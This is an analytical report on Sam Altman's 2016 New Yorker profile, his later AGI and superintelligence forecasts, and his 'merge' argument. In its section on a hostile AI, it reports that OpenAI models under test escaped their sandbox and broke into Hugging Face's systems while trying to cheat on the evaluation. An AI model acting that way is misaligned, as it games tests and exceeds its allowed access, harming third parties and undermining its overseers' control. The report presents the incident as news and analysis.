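# Sam Altman's 2016 predictions about AGI in The New Yorker, and how they have fared

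## What did Altman say in the 2016 profile, and how much of it was a forecast?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In October 2016, six years before ChatGPT came out, *The New Yorker* published a long profile of him by staff writer Tad Friend. Altman talked to Friend about machines as capable as people, humans merging with those machines, ways the world might end, and the purpose of OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Writers have gone back to the profile many times since.

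The profile was online by October 3, when Business Insider's *Tech billionaires are asking scientists for help* (2016) drew on it. It ran in the print issue of October 10, according to the San Francisco news site SFist. Its title is "Adding a Zero" in print and "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" on the web. Adam Lashinsky (2016), in *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*, gave its length as 13 magazine pages.

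Altman was 31 and president of Y Combinator, an "accelerator" that trains classes of young companies and prepares them to compete for venture capital. Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016) lists him in its first class, in the summer of 2005, with a startup called Loopt, which Green Dot bought in 2012. He took over the accelerator in 2014. Friend counted eleven graduates worth at least a billion dollars each, a figure that Enterprise's *The guy refounding one of the world's greatest accelerators* (2016) repeated. Most of the profile is about this job. OpenAI comes up often, but as a startup investor's side interest.

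OpenAI was ten months old when the profile appeared. OpenAI (2015) had introduced itself on December 11, 2015, as a nonprofit research company with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. The founders gave no date for reaching their goal, writing that it was "hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach".

What they called human-level AI is close to what most people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. OpenAI's later charter defines AGI in more commercial terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg,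 later a co-founder of DeepMind, who coined it independently in 2001.

### AI as it stood in 2016

Friend wrote that the AI of the day "hardly seems almighty yet", in a passage that John Gruber reprinted in 2023 on his technology blog, Daring Fireball. His first example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter on a Wednesday in March 2016. Users quickly taught it to post racist slogans, and by that Friday the company's head of research, Peter Lee, was "deeply sorry" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Friend's other examples were a pop song written by software, which he thought sounded like the Beatles as cyborgs, and the voice assistants Siri, Alexa and Cortana, which millions of people used for small chores. Musk told Friend that the absence of killer robots in the street was no reason to stop worrying.

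Y Combinator had its own bot, Hal9000, to help sift applications. It used a neural network, which is software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It learned from earlier applications and what had become of those companies. Friend asked what the bot was looking for. "I have no idea," Altman said. He said the unsettling thing about neural networks is that nobody knows what they are doing and they cannot tell you.

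A list of technical goals that OpenAI (2016) published that June, with Altman among its four authors, is a better measure of how far AI still had to go. They wrote that promising algorithms existed for answering questions, parsing sentences and translating, but not for more advanced aims such as carrying on a conversation or fully understanding a document. OpenAI therefore still considered ordinary conversation an unsolved problem when Altman described to Friend a machine that would do original physics.

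### What Altman said

Altman's remarks about the future fall into four groups. On AGI, Friend reported that OpenAI hoped eventually to build a system that could pass the Turing test, meaning that people conversing with it could not tell it from a human. Altman wanted a true general AI to also create and discover things out of its own curiosity.

Altman also discussed "the merge", his name for humans and machines becoming one, from dependence on devices to brain implants or uploaded minds. He told Friend that the merge had already begun and that it was "our best scenario". *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile 2026 essay in Truthdig, has the fullest quotations.

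SFist quoted Altman naming three possible catastrophes: a lethal synthetic virus, an AI that attacks people, and nations fighting with nuclear weapons over scarce resources. He had stockpiled supplies in case one of them happened.

OpenAI's purpose was to make sure AI turned out well for everybody, and Altman thought everybody should have some say in it. In a May 2024 post, *Sam Altman, then and now*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus revisited Altman's plan to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board.

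### How people read it, then and later

Lashinsky called the profile a delightful read but found it "maddening" that anyone should devote so many words to a "socially awkward futurist". He thought Altman's ideas, delivered "without a trace of irony", were what made Silicon Valley both fascinating and tedious. His example was Altman's wish to pay everyone a stipend once robots do all the work, so that the one person in a million who could create the next Apple is free to do it. SFist's writer mocked Altman as "a slightly stilted savant" with a "vague mission", and thought he and Musk were mostly complimenting themselves by taking on the job of saving the world from their own technology.

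Other early coverage, in Business Insider, The Independent and Digital Trends, focused on Friend's side remark that two unnamed tech billionaires were paying scientists to break humanity out of a computer simulation.

ChatGPT changed which parts of the profile people cared about. Gruber had enjoyed the profile when it came out. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, he came across it again and read it "with new eyes". This time he was struck by the passages about OpenAI, which had been "new and mysterious" when he first read them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back, and The Deep Dive's *An Old Profile Reveals Sam Altman Has Guns and IDF Gas Masks* focused on his survival supplies. Marcus was interested in the passage about the governance board. In July 2026, Émile Torres (2026) used the profile against Altman in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already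 Begun*, this time focusing on uploaded minds.

Most people therefore know the profile through a few lines, picked by writers with a point to make from an article whose author had already selected them from several days of conversation. Some later accounts got the lines wrong or cut their context. Digital Trends attributed the simulation sentence to Altman, while The Independent correctly attributed it to Friend. Fortune (2023) said Altman's friends discussed AI uprisings that throw nations into fights over resources, combining two disasters he had listed separately. Truthdig quoted his line about humanity's descendants conquering the galaxy or ending consciousness for good, but left out the next sentence, "What a time to be alive!" Torres included that sentence, which makes the line sound much less prophetic.

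Tone also matters in reading Altman's other remarks. He listed the catastrophes while chatting with people from a startup, whom Friend called "the Shypmates", and the list came right after his racing cars and rented planes, as another odd hobby. When Business Insider asked him about it at the time, he replied by email that his friends had "pet theories", that most of them did not expect the world to end, and that he kept the supplies "for fun". He may have been playing it down for the press, but he did joke with Friend. Big Think highlighted an exchange in which Friend remarked that he had never seen Altman go to the bathroom, and Altman promised to practice, "so you humans don't realize that I'm the A.I."

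### Sorting the statements

With those cautions, the surviving quotations can be sorted by what kind of claim Altman was making.

| Kind of statement | Example | Quoted by | What would test it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dated forecast | The chance of someone releasing a lethal synthetic virus "in the next twenty years" is "nonzero" | SFist | Almost nothing, since any chance above zero fits |
| Undated expectation | Our descendants will conquer the galaxy or extinguish consciousness | Torres | No date ever arrives at which it has failed |
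| Conditional claim | Without a merge, humans and AI will come into conflict and one will enslave the other | Truthdig | Only a world with very powerful AI and no merge |
| Wish | Uploading brains to the cloud: "I'd love that" | Truthdig | Nothing; it is a preference |
| Plan | People around the world elect members of a governance board | Marcus | Whether OpenAI set up such a board |

The virus remark is the only forecast in these excerpts with a number of years attached, but its deadline is ambiguous. Altman dated the danger from a Dutch laboratory's work on bird flu five years earlier, so his twenty years could end in 2031 or 2036. The larger problem is that he gave the probability only as "nonzero", which is too vague to score. A common way to score a forecast is to take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result; lower is better.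 "Nonzero" could mean 1% or 80%, and if nobody releases such a virus in time, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 while one of 80% scores 0.64.

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran large forecasting tournaments for American intelligence, described this problem shortly before Friend's profile came out. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) observed that prominent pundits learn to say vivid things without committing to conditions, a time frame or a likelihood, so nobody can check them. Tournament forecasters have to state all three in advance. *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015), which he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner for The Wall Street Journal, describes a 1951 intelligence estimate that called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When the analyst Sherman Kent asked his colleagues what probability they had in mind, their answers ranged from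 20% to 80%. It would be unfair to hold Altman to tournament rules for a magazine interview, but it is fair to apply them to anyone who now calls him right or wrong.

Musk is a useful comparison because he does give dates. In *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future*, Spencer Greenberg and M. collected 43 of his predictions whose deadlines had passed and found that 7, about 16%, had come true on time. They excluded predictions without an explicit or implied deadline because such a prediction "can never be false", only true or not true yet. The same rule would exclude most of what Altman told Friend about the long run. They also excluded things that Musk could easily bring about himself, which would rule out the governance board, since Altman co-chaired the organization that would have had to create it. What became of the board is evidence of whether he follows through, but very weak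 evidence of his ability to predict.

A few remarks fit none of the five kinds. "The merge has begun" is a claim about 2016, and whether it was true depends on how broadly one defines merging. Altman's requirement that a real general AI create things is a standard for judging later forecasts.

Altman's unscorable remarks might still deserve credit for direction. Dan Luu, who graded the records of well-known futurists in 2022, gave Ray Kurzweil 7% on predictions definite enough to check. He could not score Bill Gates and the old Microsoft leadership because their time frames were too vague, but he still credited them with "uncanny accuracy" about where technology was going. Luu also warned that poor predictors often pick out a few old statements that sound vaguely like something that happened and use them to promote their next predictions, and this warning applies to Altman's remarks as well.

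Even a forecast with a date would be hard to judge, because people disagree about what counts as AGI. Gruber ended his 2023 post by declaring that ChatGPT passed the Turing test and that AGI, if "nascent", was already "the present". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, tested across ten domains such as reasoning and memory. On that scale GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before Gruber's post, scores 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57%. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a somewhat different set of ten abilities and compare the machine with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. As late as March 2026 they saw no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI. A 2016 forecast that AGI would arrive by 2023 would be right by Gruber's standard and a long way off by the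 others. Altman's own standard was a machine that makes discoveries because it wants to know, so passing for human in conversation would not have been enough.

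## When did Altman expect AGI, and how have his dates fared?

Lashinsky, SFist and Gruber all reported on the profile, but none of them quotes Altman giving a year for AGI, and neither do later critics such as Marcus and Torres. Altman's writing from that time suggests he was reluctant to name one. In two blog posts in 2015, he guessed that superhuman machine intelligence was probably decades away, but added that self-improving software made it hard to have a strong opinion on whether it would take ten years or a hundred.

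In his 2017 post *The Merge*, Altman wrote that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess the year in which humans and machines would merge, or in which AI or a genetically enhanced species would overtake humans. "Most guesses seem to be between 2025 and 2075," he wrote. His own prediction was that it would probably happen "sooner than most people think". The range came from other people's guesses about something other than AGI, though it is easy to mistake for Altman's own forecast.

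### The dated forecasts

Altman became more willing to give dates after ChatGPT's release. In 2023, he and two OpenAI colleagues said AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he expected "quite capable" systems by the end of the decade, "and possibly somewhat sooner than that".

His best-known date comes from *The Intelligence Age*, posted on September 23, 2024, in which Altman (2024) wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Invents Bizarre New Unit of Time*, made fun of the unit, and Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, called it "pretty open-ended". From the day of the post, 2,000 days end on March 16, 2030, and 3,000 days on December 10, 2032. Morris also considered 5,000 days, which would run to June 2038, about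 eight years after the 2,000-day date. Altman added that it might take longer, so missing any of these dates would not prove him wrong. By early December 2026, about 800 days had passed.

Altman's January 2025 post "Reflections" gave no date for AGI, though people still cite it as a forecast of AGI in 2025. He wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and in the next sentence that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, might start working for companies that year. TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025) combined the two claims into a prediction of AGI that year, while VentureBeat (2025) correctly noted that the post put no timeline on AGI. Two weeks after the post, amid rumors that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, Altman wrote on X, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." *Sam Altman tells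 AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he also told fans to cut their expectations "100x".

Altman made the later forecasts in essays, on podcasts and in remarks to the press. In June 2025 he published *The Gentle Singularity*, which gave a short timetable for the next two years, and that December he wrote OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) for the company's anniversary. Between the two essays, he gave the German newspaper Die Welt a date of 2030, which Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2026) quotes. He made his two remarks about the singularity on podcasts, as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (2026). The forecast with the nearest deadline comes from an interview with TIME. The table doesn't quote it directly because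 Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) paraphrases it.

| When | What Altman said | Source | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Superintelligence is possible "in a few thousand days", but could need more time | Morris | 2030 at the earliest, on the usual sense of "few" | Open |
| January 2025 | "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" | TechRadar | No date | Untestable until someone builds it |
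| January 2025 | "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | TechRadar | End of 2025 | Agents arrived; their effect on companies is less clear |
| June 2025 | "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights" | Altman | End of 2026 | Met, by Altman's account |
| June 2025 | 2027 may bring "robots that can do tasks in the real world" | Altman | End of 2027 | Open |
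| September 2025 | By 2030, "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" | Quiroz-Gutierrez | 2030 | Not yet due |
| December 2025 | "In ten more years, I believe we are almost certain to build superintelligence" | OpenAI | End of 2035 | Open |
| July 2026 | "We're now, like, in the singularity" | ABC News | Already | See below |
| August 2026 | OpenAI will declare that it has achieved AGI internally (paraphrase) | Latent Space | December 2026 | A few weeks left |
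| December 6, 2026 | "we are on the eve of the singularity" | Stanciuc | Soon | See below |

Altman's dates for superintelligence vary considerably. In June 2025, the month of *The Gentle Singularity*, he told an audience of startup founders that "in 10 or 20 years", unless something went hugely wrong, everyone would have unimaginable superintelligence, according to a transcript from The Singju Post. That means 2035 to 2045, but in the Die Welt interview three months later he gave 2030. These statements need not contradict each other, since someone can think superintelligence fairly likely by 2030 and almost certain by 2035. But apart from "almost certain" in the anniversary post, Altman rarely says how likely he thinks a date is, so it is hard to tell whether he has changed his mind.

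His remarks about the singularity are harder to reconcile. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon". He described it as in the singularity in July 2026, but on the eve of it that December. Taken literally, the December remark places humanity at an earlier stage than the July one. ABC News took the word to mean that AI can now improve itself, while Stanciuc took it to mean the point where AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it. Altman may have meant something different each time. He had also written that "the singularity happens bit by bit", in which case it has no particular date.

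Three days after the July podcast came out, Invest Like the Best released an interview in which Altman said that AGI itself had not arrived but was very close. 龙 published a Chinese translation in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. Altman found it hard to say what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 could not do, but he said the model could not keep learning as it worked or carry out complex physical tasks on its own.

Two of the forecasts in the table had short deadlines and have largely come true, but Altman's hedges limit the credit he can take. If "will likely" meant 70%, and current models do find novel insights, as Altman says, the forecast about insights scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, where lower is better. If "may" meant 50%, the forecast about agents scores 0.25, which a 50% forecast gets whether or not it comes true.

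OpenAI also met a target for an automated "AI research intern". Latent Space reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had aimed for one by September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, reported that Altman announced on September 29 that OpenAI had it. This shows that OpenAI could plan its own research a year ahead. It is weaker evidence of forecasting ability, because OpenAI set the target, built the system and decided that the system qualified. The forecast about AGI by the end of 2026 has the same weakness, because it predicts that OpenAI will declare AGI, which OpenAI can choose to do.

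### The profile's own markers

Friend's article contains some milestones without dates. The passage that Gruber reprinted lists a household robot that could set and clear a table among OpenAI's "immediate goals" and passing the Turing test as a "longer-term" one, but passing the Turing test came first.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, the judges picked it as the person 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual person. They picked GPT-4o, which had no character to play, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Gruber declared in 2023 that ChatGPT passed, but he was probably early, because GPT-4o is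 newer than any model he could have used then. Five minutes is a short conversation, but GPT-4.5 passed the test as Friend described it.

In the Invest Like the Best interview, Altman expected robots to have their equivalent of ChatGPT's launch in two or three years, so in 2028 or 2029. He meant a moment when ordinary people can type an instruction and watch a robot carry it out, rather than watch a video of a robot dog. This is a higher bar than his 2025 forecast of robots that "can do tasks", and he could be right about both. But a decade after OpenAI listed the table-setting robot as an immediate goal, Altman was still saying that useful household robots were in the future.

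Altman's requirement for a true general AI went beyond both. In Friend's paraphrase, such an AI should discover "a property of quantum physics" or invent a kind of art "simply to gratify its own itch to know and to make". This requirement includes both an ability and a motive, and the evidence for the two is very different.

On the December 2026 podcast that Stanciuc covered, Altman said that "even the current models are obviously capable of net new discovery." A year earlier, in the anniversary post, he had written that OpenAI had an AI better than most of the smartest people at the hardest intellectual competitions. The claim about discovery is much larger, because competition questions have answers that somebody already knows.

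The quantum physics example requires more than a correct calculation, because someone first has to think to look for the property. It is hard to say what would count as a new art form, since critics and audiences usually decide that years later.

None of this shows curiosity. One test would be to give a system a lot of computing time and no task, and see whether it chose its own questions and kept pursuing them. Even a positive result could be disputed, because developers can train a system to seek novelty. Altman seems to have dropped curiosity from his later standards. On the December podcast, he described people using the next models, with a lot of computing power and suitable data, to invent things from video games to, perhaps, nanobots.

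### What counts as AGI

Altman complained in 2015 that people changed the definition of machine intelligence whenever a program got good at something, such as chess. Critics could now make the same complaint about him. In 2016 he expected a true general AI to make discoveries. In 2025 he told Die Welt that when AI could make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own", it would start to feel like something "we could properly call superintelligence". The later standard is somewhat stricter, since it requires discoveries beyond human reach, but he was now using much of what he had once required of AGI to describe superintelligence, which made AGI an easier target.

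He has also gone back and forth on whether OpenAI has reached AGI. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a short post about a 2026 Forbes profile, quotes him saying that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told Forbes that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs".

At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2024, Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", with a long stretch of further progress between AGI and superintelligence. OpenAI had once written that AGI could "elevate humanity", and Alex Heath, who reported on Altman's appearance, thought he was now trying to lower expectations. Altman's guess is the best defense of his shifting use of the term. If nothing dramatic happens when a system first reaches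 AGI, the exact definition matters less. In July 2026 he admitted that the standard for AGI does shift, and said that he and his colleagues in 2019 would have called the current models AGI.

That admission counts partly in Altman's favor, since someone trying to claim success by loosening the definition would hardly keep adding requirements such as continual learning and physical work. The continual learning requirement can be traced to the profile, where Altman told Friend that babies "take years to learn anything interesting" and that researchers who stumbled on a baby's algorithm would get bored and shut it down. But a forecaster who can change the definition in either direction can't really be wrong, so Altman's AGI dates deserve little weight unless he fixes the definition beforehand.

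### How good is the record?

Altman's dates are not extreme for his industry. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasted Altman's 2030 date with a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027. TechRadar mentioned that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had forecast AGI by 2029.

Altman was too cautious on at least one question, how much computing power to buy. In the Invest Like the Best interview, he recalled that at the start of 2025 OpenAI's biggest worry was whether revenue would keep up with the computing power it was buying, so the company branched out into consumer apps and media as a hedge. Revenue across the industry then grew faster than expected. Suppliers had once called OpenAI crazy for wanting so much computing power, but Altman concluded that the company had not bet enough on it.

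The forecast of AGI by the end of 2026 fits badly with that interview. Less than a month before Latent Space reported the forecast, Altman named physical work as one of the two things GPT-5.6 lacked and said the breakthrough in robotics was two or three years off. If AGI has to include physical work, a December announcement would be too early by his own estimate. He could avoid the conflict by excluding physical work, which is arguably allowed under the charter because its definition requires only "most" economically valuable work.

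Altman's clearest admission that he expected too much too soon is about the software industry. In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, published in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), he said that after GPT-4 came out in 2023 he had expected AI to upend the industry quickly. But people kept buying from the same companies and working in the same ways. He included himself, saying that he had OpenAI's Codex agent to handle his email and to-do lists but still did much of that work by hand, as he had for twenty years. He said that everyone had been too aggressive about timelines, and that he was partly glad change was slower because it would be smoother.

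He had started to correct this mistake well before he admitted it. In September 2024, in the same post as the "few thousand days", he wrote that "most jobs will change more slowly than most people think". His forecasts of what models would be able to do have held up fairly well since then. But his forecast that agents would change companies' output in 2025 depended on how fast companies would change, which he had misjudged in 2023.

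## What dangers did Altman foresee, and would merging with machines avert them?

According to SFist, Altman had prepared for a lethal synthetic virus, an attack by AI or a nuclear war over scarce resources by stockpiling guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water and Israeli army gas masks. He also had land in Big Sur, on the California coast, that he could fly to. Friend added that Altman's backup plan for a pandemic was to fly with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand.

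The preparations are weak evidence of how likely he thought a catastrophe was, because someone rich enough to own five racing cars can afford to prepare for a 1% risk. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine after a nuclear explosion, but nothing on the list would do much against a hostile AI. New Zealand, his planned refuge, closed its border to most foreigners when a pandemic came in 2020.

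### A lethal synthetic virus

The Dutch laboratory that Altman mentioned had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus to make it more contagious. When he said that the chance of a release then became "nonzero", he presumably meant that it had become big enough to worry about. The chance was already above zero, since American researchers had built a working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence in 2002.

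No event could disprove the claim that the chance of a release is "nonzero", and even a definite number would be hard to test by now. Suppose an optimist puts the chance at 1% a year and a pessimist puts it at 5%. Over twenty years these come to about 18% and 64%, and both people could truthfully say "nonzero". The chance of ten years without a release is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, on the optimist's estimate and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, on the pessimist's. A quiet decade therefore shifts the odds between them by a factor of only 1.5. The same reasoning applies to the nuclear war over scarce resources that Altman worried about. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but ten more years without one are weak evidence about whether he was right to worry.

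COVID-19 doesn't settle the virus claim either. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from an infected animal or a laboratory accident. If it came from an animal, it has nothing to do with what Altman described. A laboratory accident would count only if someone had engineered the virus, since laboratories also keep viruses collected from wild animals. The pandemic did show how much harm a new virus can do, which is a reason to take even a small chance of an engineered one seriously.

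AI has since become part of this danger. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both put stricter safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Altman listed the virus and the hostile AI as separate scenarios, but a malicious person could use an obedient AI to make the virus.

### An AI that attacks

Of these scenarios, the AI attack has come closest to happening. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21. Altman called the breach "a significant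 security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

A month later, OpenAI concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the incident happened mainly because the models were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere. The break-in did not improve their scores. The company called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI had been running the models with reduced safeguards to find out what they could do. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company had also failed to act on several earlier signs that models were escaping their test environments.

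Whether this was "A.I. that attacks us" depends on how literally one takes the phrase. The models attacked a company without being told to, but they were not hostile to people, and the immediate damage was limited. Laws in California and New York require AI companies to report an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over a billion dollars. According to Booth, neither law required OpenAI to disclose this one. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, complained that lobbying had weakened it and that his original version would have covered the break-in.

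Experts also disagreed about how much the incident shows about AI and how much about OpenAI's security. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, asked Booth what to expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain the current ones. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit safety at nuclear plants, pointed out that such test environments are "notoriously insecure" and that OpenAI had not truly sealed this one off. Both are probably right. A physically disconnected machine would have contained these models, but companies want to sell agents that use the internet.

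On a podcast released four days after the disclosure, Altman declared that the singularity had arrived and said it would be "hugely positive, awesome for the world", according to ABC News.

### The case for merging

In 2016 Altman's answer to a hostile AI was for humans to become part of it. His remarks to Friend, together with his 2017 essay *The Merge*, amount to an argument in five steps:

1. People will build AI smarter than themselves, and probably nobody can stop this.
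2. Humans and that AI will both want to be in charge, and only one of them can be.
3. Unless they merge, humans will enslave the AI or the AI will enslave humans.
4. If they merge, everyone will be on one team and care about everyone else.
5. A merge is therefore the best outcome, and it has already begun.

The prediction of conflict holds up fairly well, though for a different reason from the one Altman gave. He imagined two species competing for dominance. Evolution gave animals their drives, but an AI gets its aims from training, and Altman wrote in the essay that algorithms "optimize for what their creators tell them to optimize for". An AI with no desire to dominate could still end up fighting people for control, because almost any task is easier with more access and resources. In the Hugging Face incident, a small example of this, the models took over other people's computers to look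 for answers to a test.

Neither side has to enslave the other, because people might learn to train AI that reliably does what they want, or decide not to build AI that they can't control. Altman described a similar plan in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He wrote that the best path might be to solve the alignment problem, which means guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. If that worked, people would not need to merge with AI to be safe from it.

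Altman's claim that a merge would put everyone on one team is the weakest part of his argument. Humans already belong to one species, yet one of the three catastrophes he named was humans fighting each other with nuclear weapons. Merged minds could also fight over scarce resources, and a merge would not stop someone from releasing a virus. Even if it worked exactly as he hoped, it would address only one of the three dangers.

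Hudson (2017) noted in *We're not in the merge*, a reply to the 2017 essay, that Altman was assuming "the machines will want to bring us with them". A superintelligent AI strong enough to enslave humanity would probably have little to gain from adding human brains to itself, so people would have to merge while they could still set the terms.

### Would merged humans still be human?

The harshest critic of the merge is the philosopher Émile Torres, who wrote both the Truthdig essay and the July 2026 article in The Nation. Torres mainly objects that merging would itself be a form of extinction. Uploaded people would have no bodies, would not age and could share memories directly with others, so Torres would consider them a new species. In Truthdig, Torres concluded that the only way Altman offers humanity to avoid extinction "is to go extinct".

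The best reply is that most people care more about the survival of particular people, and what those people value, than about a biological category. If someone replaced failing parts of their brain one at a time and kept their memories and affections throughout, it would be strange to say they had died along the way. Torres accepts that pacemakers, cochlear implants and electrodes for Parkinson's disease improve people without turning them into something else, which makes it hard to say where the line falls. The reply is much weaker for uploading. A computer copy of a brain might have all of its owner's memories and still be someone else, in which case the owner is dead. Altman seems willing to take that chance, since Torres reports that he has arranged for Nectome, a startup, to digitize his brain after his death.

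Torres also argues that the rich would keep the merge for themselves, and that Altman expects AI to enslave everyone who stays out. The worry about access is reasonable, because Altman's 2025 plan would make superintelligence cheap but not necessarily brain implants. The claim about enslavement goes further than the quotations support. Altman told Friend what he expected in a world without a merge, and in 2025 he wrote that many people would live "in much the same way" while some would "plug in".

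That softer picture is a problem for his original argument, though. If many people never merge, humanity and AI do not become one team. Those people would live alongside machines and merged humans far more capable than they are, which is the situation the merge was supposed to prevent.

### From phones to Merge Labs

Altman uses the word "merge" very loosely when he claims that the merge has already begun. His evidence in 2017 was that phones "tell us what to do when", that social media feeds determine how people feel and that search engines decide what they think. He wrote that becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" could also count. If this is merging, there is much more of it now. Torres cites a Common Sense Media study in which 72% of American teenagers had used AI for companionship. When Torres asked a class of 350 university students whether they knew of a classmate who had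 used a chatbot to generate an entire assignment, two-thirds raised their hands.

But this kind of merging does nothing to prevent conflict. A person who depends on a phone does not share its maker's goals or control its software. Altman admitted in the essay to having "a very hard time resisting what the algorithms want me to do", which sounds more like a mild version of the machine winning. He had offered social media feeds as evidence of the merge, but eight years later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he used them as his example of misaligned AI because they exploit people's short-term preferences against their long-term ones.

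Only a merge in the strict sense, through implants or uploading, could put humans and AI on one team, and that has barely started. The implants that Torres mentions treat illness or restore hearing, but don't connect anyone's mind to an AI. Altman wrote in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly", and suggested that people might have "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" by 2035. These would pass signals directly between a brain and a computer, carrying a lot of information per second.

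Altman has helped found Merge Labs, a company that develops brain-computer interfaces. The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* cited an August report in the Financial Times that valued the company at $850 million before it had fully launched. Merge Labs launched publicly on January 15, 2026, with seed funding that SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) put at $252 million, citing Bloomberg, or $250 million, citing TechCrunch. The article named Bain Capital and the video game billionaire Gabe Newell among the reported investors.

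OpenAI also invested but did not disclose its terms, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman*. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI promised to work with the startup on AI models for science and listed the startup's co-founders as three researchers, the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, and Altman "in a personal capacity". Even in a personal capacity, Altman had a conflict of interest, since the company he runs was investing in another that he had helped to start. Bowden (2026), in *Sam Altman's Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*, called the investment "circular".

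Bowden reported that Merge Labs plans to connect with neurons without surgery, using molecules instead of electrodes. Musk's rival company, Neuralink, uses computer chips. If Merge Labs' method works, far more people might accept it than would agree to brain surgery. The company's stated mission is to bridge "biological and artificial intelligence", and OpenAI described the technology as a more direct way for people to tell a computer what they want. Even a much better input device would not give the person and the AI the same goals, and a fast connection into the brain could also give the AI more influence over the person.

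A more modest case for the merge is that people will need it to keep up. The newsletter Hyperdimensional says it is hard to imagine humans keeping their "collective grasp on the world" without an accelerated fusion with machines. This argument applies if the world becomes too fast and complicated for unaided people to understand, even without a war between species. But the implants would have to arrive before superintelligence, which Altman has said could come by 2030, so the timing will be close at best.

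### Limits instead of a merge

In 2026 Altman began to talk much more about human control. In May he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". In his August interview with Senra he said that people should "deeply control the future", as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). He added that "society and the model will evolve together", an idea close to the "co-evolution" in his 2017 essay. By early November he was warning against handing decisions over to AI, according to Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* (2026).

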